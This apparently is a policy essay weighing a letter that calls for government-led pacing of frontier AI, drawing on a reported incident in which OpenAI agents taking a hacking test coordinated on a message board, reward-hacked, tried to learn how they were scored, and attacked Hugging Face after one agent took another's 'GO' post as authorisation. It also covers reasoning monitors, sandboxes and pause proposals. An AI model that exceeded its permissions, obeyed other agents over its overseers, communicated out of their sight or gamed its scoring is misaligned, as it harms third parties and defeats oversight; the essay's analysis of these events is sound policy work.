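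His description of the hack goes somewhat beyond the evidence. He calls the agents essentially a "fanatically devoted collective", and many of them did sacrifice their own chances for the group. But most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board, and those that did often overwrote each other's work. He also describes the targets as unrelated to the agents' task, but the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how their test was scored.

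The essay explains why Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for a slowdown. It is much less useful for explaining why he signed the letter in July. His company had already called for a coordinated brake in June, and the self-sacrifice and attempts to fool the scorer that he stresses in September did not become public until 26 August.

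## Whether the two reasons justify building ways to slow AI

A government could accept that AI may soon do most AI research and that OpenAI lost track of its own agents, and still reject the letter's request. It could instead tell the companies to build better sandboxes or to restrain themselves, or decide that any slowdown would only help China. The signatories have to defend their last three premises, about needing time, competitive pressure and missing tools, against these objections.

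### Repairs or more time

After a break-in, people usually ask for better security, and OpenAI has improved its own considerably. By late August the company was isolating its research agents more thoroughly and cutting more of them off from the internet. Its software for monitoring models' written reasoning had not been running during the ExploitGym test, but OpenAI now requires it whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The company also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a run. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Had that rule applied to the alert of 27 June, OpenAI would probably have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in.

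Better security and a slower frontier are not really alternatives, because security work slows research in practice, even though in principle it need not. OpenAI paused some of its training to do this work, moved staff to security and alignment, and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also adds to the computing power that models use, by about 20% for the models it covered, according to an OpenAI estimate in August. At that rate, a company that used all its chips for monitored agents could run about 17% fewer agents than a rival that had the same chips and skipped the monitoring.

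Other repairs are still research problems. OpenAI wants its agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them, and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. It is building training exercises for all three, but warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Ethan Perez's remark that no lab has a robust solution applies mostly to these repairs. A sandbox can make up for an untrustworthy agent only while the agent stays inside, but a company that wants agents to do its research has to give them access to its code, chips and training data.

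Dario Amodei bases his case for an extra year or two on these unsolved problems. He compares alignment work on 2023's models to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", but thinks researchers can learn plenty from today's models. The hack supports this view, because the outside investigators learned a lot about how agents recruit and influence one another from about 1,300 transcripts, and no model from 2023 could have produced similar transcripts.

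Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the letter, thought its phrases about emerging risks and oversight were "a little vague" and listed what he would do with the time gained by slowing AI. His list, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, includes much better interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), stronger means of control, detailed studies of individual incidents, and plenty of practice for independent auditors. Most of these depend on people gaining experience, so more computing power alone would not speed them up.

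Extra time helps little, however, if nobody uses it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, believed that about 20 of the company's more than 1,000 researchers were working on alignment and control for self-improving AI. At that level, an extra year would add 20 person-years of work. OpenAI could add the same amount within a year, without a delay, by moving another 20 people to this work. Moving them from capabilities research would slow the company a little, but much less than a year's delay would.

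If, as Amodei argues, researchers could learn little about today's dangers from the models of 2023, they may also learn little from today's models about the dangers of models two years from now. During a single long pause, they would eventually run out of things to study. Extra time would be more useful if companies spread it out, with a longer interval after each new model. This is a good reason to prefer pacing to a pause, and Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

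### What a hacking test can show about AI research

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so their behaviour is relevant only to whether people could control the results if AI progress accelerated. It isn't evidence that progress is about to accelerate.

How much the hack should worry someone depends on how likely they already think a rapid acceleration is. As an invented example, suppose someone gives the acceleration a 20% chance and thinks that, if it happened, there would be a 30% chance of people losing control. The combined risk is 6%. If the hack raises the second estimate to 50%, the combined risk rises to 10%. For someone who gives the acceleration only a 1% chance, the same change raises the risk from 0.3% to 0.5%. The hack should therefore add little worry for anyone who thinks automated research is decades away.

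It is also debatable whether a hacking test should change anyone's mind about the control of research agents. One reason to think it should is that the trouble began during ordinary training, when the agents started their first message board, rather than during hacking. OpenAI blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over one another's goals. An agent doing AI research could do all four. It would often have a score to improve, and it would sometimes be working on an idea that could never succeed.

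The last of these patterns is perhaps the most worrying for research. One agent in the July attack considered running code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In a company that automated its research, agents would constantly hand work to one another, and a bad instruction could spread among them in the same way.

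The hacking test also differed from automated research in important ways. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so they were already looking for flaws, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that would normally stop them. Before the hack, OpenAI was monitoring its models' reasoning in many large training runs and in "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. The agents helping with OpenAI's research in July were therefore probably under closer watch than the ones taking the test. This difference in supervision weakens the inference from the hack to automated research more than the subject of the test does. The hack is still some evidence about automated research, because the first message board arose in training, where OpenAI had at least some monitoring, and the agents went on using it for weeks.

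Jakub Pachocki made a more modest connection between the two reasons at a press briefing on 18 August. According to OpenAI, he expected models to improve much faster than in the past, and this was why the company was putting more emphasis on safeguards. His argument doesn't depend on hacking and research being similar. If OpenAI needed most of the summer to fix the weaknesses its July models had exploited, and the next models arrive sooner than the last ones, the company will have less time for the next repairs.

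### Whether companies could slow down alone

Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the letter by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found this the most common theme among the hostile responses. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested this idea by holding back some of their own work.

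| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that lacked stricter security | Until each project met the new standard |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
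| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given at the time |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

The first of these steps came from a hacking test, not from the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns.

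The delay was short. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described much stronger protections against harmful use.

Sinofsky was partly right, because OpenAI slowed down without a law or an agreement, and before any rival announced a slowdown. But it slowed only part of its work. In mid-August its researchers were still making heavy use of agents, so the pause did not stop the automation of AI research, which was the signatories' main worry. Two weeks is also very little at the current rate of progress. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so even if all progress had stopped for two weeks, the horizon would have been less than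 10% shorter as a result.

The competitive harm also seems to have been small. OpenAI called it significant but gave no figure. Nolan described two companies competing to appear the most careful without slowing so much that customers would leave. When Anthropic announced its 14-day limit and its six-week delay, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company. The companies have shown that they can withstand delays of weeks, but nobody has yet tried to slow down for long enough to lose the lead, which is when the pressure described in the fourth premise would be greatest.

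Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for what they had paused. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training for several weeks after incidents with its own models, so its pause may already have begun when the article appeared. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run was on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted what was apparently the same run two days later, and nobody outside the company could tell whether its evidence was good.

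Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, co-founded Guidelight, one of the two nonprofits that helped organise the letter. He told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Anthropic similarly asked for a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible in its own announcement.

Earlier promises show why verification matters. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause. In the letter, which Mowshowitz reprints, he reminded OpenAI that it had said in 2025 it would "halt further development" at the critical level until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI did hold back some work, and then judged that its new safeguards were strong enough. It may well have been right, but it was judging its own compliance while reportedly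 preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Nolan.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further than Sinofsky. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Irving denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. A company's research may be so dangerous that stopping is rational even if nobody else stops. Suppose a company values winning the race at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If its own research adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, the expected loss from carrying on is 5, which is less than the value of winning. If the research adds 15 points, the expected loss is 15, and the company should stop whatever its rivals do. Irving also thinks that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz did not believe that the danger was that great yet, but was much less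 confident of this than two weeks earlier.

The best reply to Sinofsky, which the signatories left out, is that a company can slow down by itself but may break competition law if it agrees with its competitors to slow down together. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests an agreement under the Defense Production Act, with narrow exemptions from antitrust law, so that companies could share security practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays. Only a government can grant such exemptions, so on this point the signatories were right to appeal to government.

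### China

The economist Christian Catalini responded to the letter by asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?", The Next Web reports. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that a global pacing body would fail to constrain China and leave America more vulnerable. The technology investor David Sacks has made the same complaint about AI regulation in general. Fortune (2026) quotes him warning that a testing agency, "a DMV for AI", would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

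Catalini's question is a better objection to an American slowdown than to the letter. The signatories ask for an international effort because they agree that no country will want to slow down alone. The AI Daily Brief argues that they knew no plan could work without China and should have said so in the letter. The objection is still serious, because an international effort might fail, and the United States would then have to choose between slowing down alone and not slowing down.

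The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the US would lose less ground to China by slowing down alone than it might seem. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. These companies might also steal American models and methods. If the American frontier moved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal, so China would slow down too.

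This argument has a limit that a little arithmetic makes clear. Suppose the United States is L months ahead, and that every month of American delay also delays China by a fraction s of a month. Each month of delay then uses up 1 − s months of the lead, so the United States can slow down for at most

L / (1 − s)

months before China draws level. With a lead of eight months and no effect on China, the maximum is eight months. If half the delay passes on to China, it is 16 months, and if three quarters does, it is 32. Amodei's extra year or two might therefore be possible without China's agreement, but only if Chinese companies depend heavily on American ones. They would also have a strong incentive to become less dependent as soon as the slowdown began.

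Amodei's own reply relies less on copying. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reduces it to two claims, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and that it is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The main alternative is to restrict exports of AI chips. This is compatible with Lifland's argument and would make L larger, but it may also make China less willing to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to pursue both export restrictions and cooperation, and welcomes a hotline that the White House has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is far short of an agreement to slow down, but it does suggest that the two governments can cooperate on incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where both would want an early warning.

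Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, gave a different answer to worries about falling behind. He wrote that he and most of the signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, with AI still improving much faster than it does now. On this view, America would give up only part of a future acceleration. That would reassure someone who fears stagnation, but someone who expects China to accelerate at full speed would still worry about America falling behind.

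### Incumbents, auditors and governments

Some critics think the leading companies want rules that would keep everyone else out. The headline of an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The letter fits this accusation poorly, because a limit on how fast the most capable models improve would bind their makers and give other companies time to catch up. Compulsory tests are more open to the charge, because a small company would find it harder to pay for them.

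Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, makes a more careful version of the argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere, but calls the September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The plan's first step is for every leading company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government makes them.

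Karpf expects the evaluators to lose their independence because of money. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who sits among its staff, does similar work with the same data and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

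Some evidence already supports Karpf's worry. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack admitted that fear of putting off other companies had affected some of their wording, though they still published damaging findings. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, since a company could no longer refuse to invite an evaluator back. Amodei's November essay partly addresses Karpf's worry by proposing that a law require embedded evaluators, although a law would not by itself settle who pays them.

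Amodei's best answer to the charge of self-interest is in the same essay. Companies that write their own regulations usually want something in return, such as protection from lawsuits or from stricter state laws. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the federal law "should not protect AI companies from liability". Anthropic would gain little from these positions if it only wanted comfortable rules.

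One critic, who posts on X as Suhail, would rather regulate the company that releases an unsafe model than the whole industry. That rule would not have covered the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI never released the research model that carried out most of the attack.

Other critics fear the government more than the companies. The AI Daily Brief calls the signatories naive about the people who make AI policy in Washington, and warns that "once power is handed to the government, it does not come back". Several signatories express the same fear in their comments on the letter's website. Hammond replies that doing nothing would also concentrate power. If one company's AI starts to improve itself far faster than anyone else's, the people who run that company could become more powerful than any regulator. This argument depends on the forecast that one company will pull far ahead. If automated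 research instead brings steady progress and several companies stay level, a new government power over AI would be the larger danger.

### What pacing would involve

Many of these arguments are hard to settle because the signatories never say what pacing would involve. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean controlling when AI above a specified capability level first appears in a given jurisdiction.

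They also dispute part of the letter's fifth premise. They think the US government could require American companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation", though preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly. If they are right, the signatories exaggerate when they write that the tools do not exist, at least for a slowdown within one country. The government still lacks a good tool and a way to check compliance abroad. This strengthens Dawn Song's case for preparing early, because a government that already has a crude tool may use it in a crisis.

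Lifland and colleagues describe four options:

- A temporary ban on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including building more capable models.
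- A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A ceiling on risk, judged by outside assessors, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Over a year, 1% a month adds up to more than 11%.

The fifth and sixth proposals are Amodei's embedded evaluators and the waiting period he wants before a company can use a new model to improve the next one. What is known about July is enough to judge roughly whether each would have prevented the hack or would limit automated research.

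| Proposal | The Hugging Face hack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more capable models | Would probably have prevented it, if in force before OpenAI trained the research model | Would stop it from producing better models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Might have made it smaller | Would leave it very little computing power |
| Only older models may do AI research | No effect, since the agents were taking a test | Would limit it directly |
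| Ceiling on risk | Depends on whether assessors noticed the message board | Depends on how dangerous assessors judged it |
| Embedded evaluators | Might have reported the warnings of May and June | Would reveal it but not limit it |
| Waiting period for new models | No effect | Would limit it, depending on the length |

If minimum shares for safety research had been in force, OpenAI could have counted its ExploitGym test toward them, because it was running the test to find out how dangerous its models were. It would then have had to publish the agents' transcripts, and outsiders might have spotted the message board. But publishing a record of how to break into real software is dangerous, and Lifland and colleagues allow limited exceptions to the publication requirement.

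Most proposals that directly limit automated research would have done little about the hack. Embedded evaluators might have caught it early, but they would do little to limit automated research. Someone who supports the letter because of the hack should therefore ask for different tools from someone who supports it because of self-improvement. The letter's wording was broad enough for both to sign, but a government would have to choose between the two sets of tools or pay for both.

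Anthropic's 14-day limit is the only waiting period that any company has announced. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers it almost worthless. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes, as an optimistic case, that after self-improvement takes off, Claude will need six more generations to reach the level of capability that worries him. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The law Amodei proposes would require waits of 60 to 90 days, according to the Reuters report that Parekh cites. Six of those would come to 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half.

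A 14-day wait between model generations would barely slow a company down at today's pace, but it could matter more if progress became very fast. Hammond expects fully automated research to produce improvements as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least once every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. At that speed, six generations would take six days without the wait and at least 84 days with it. The 14-day wait would limit an intelligence explosion to 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

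All of these figures are too generous, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while the new one waits. The nine-month rule is much harder to get around. At METR's rate of progress, a model nine months behind the newest has a time horizon less than a fifth as long, so it would be a much weaker research assistant. A company would therefore also lose far more by obeying the rule. Anthropic could adopt a 14-day wait on its own, and its shares could rise the same morning, but it is unlikely to accept a nine-month wait unless OpenAI has to do the same and each can verify that the other complies.
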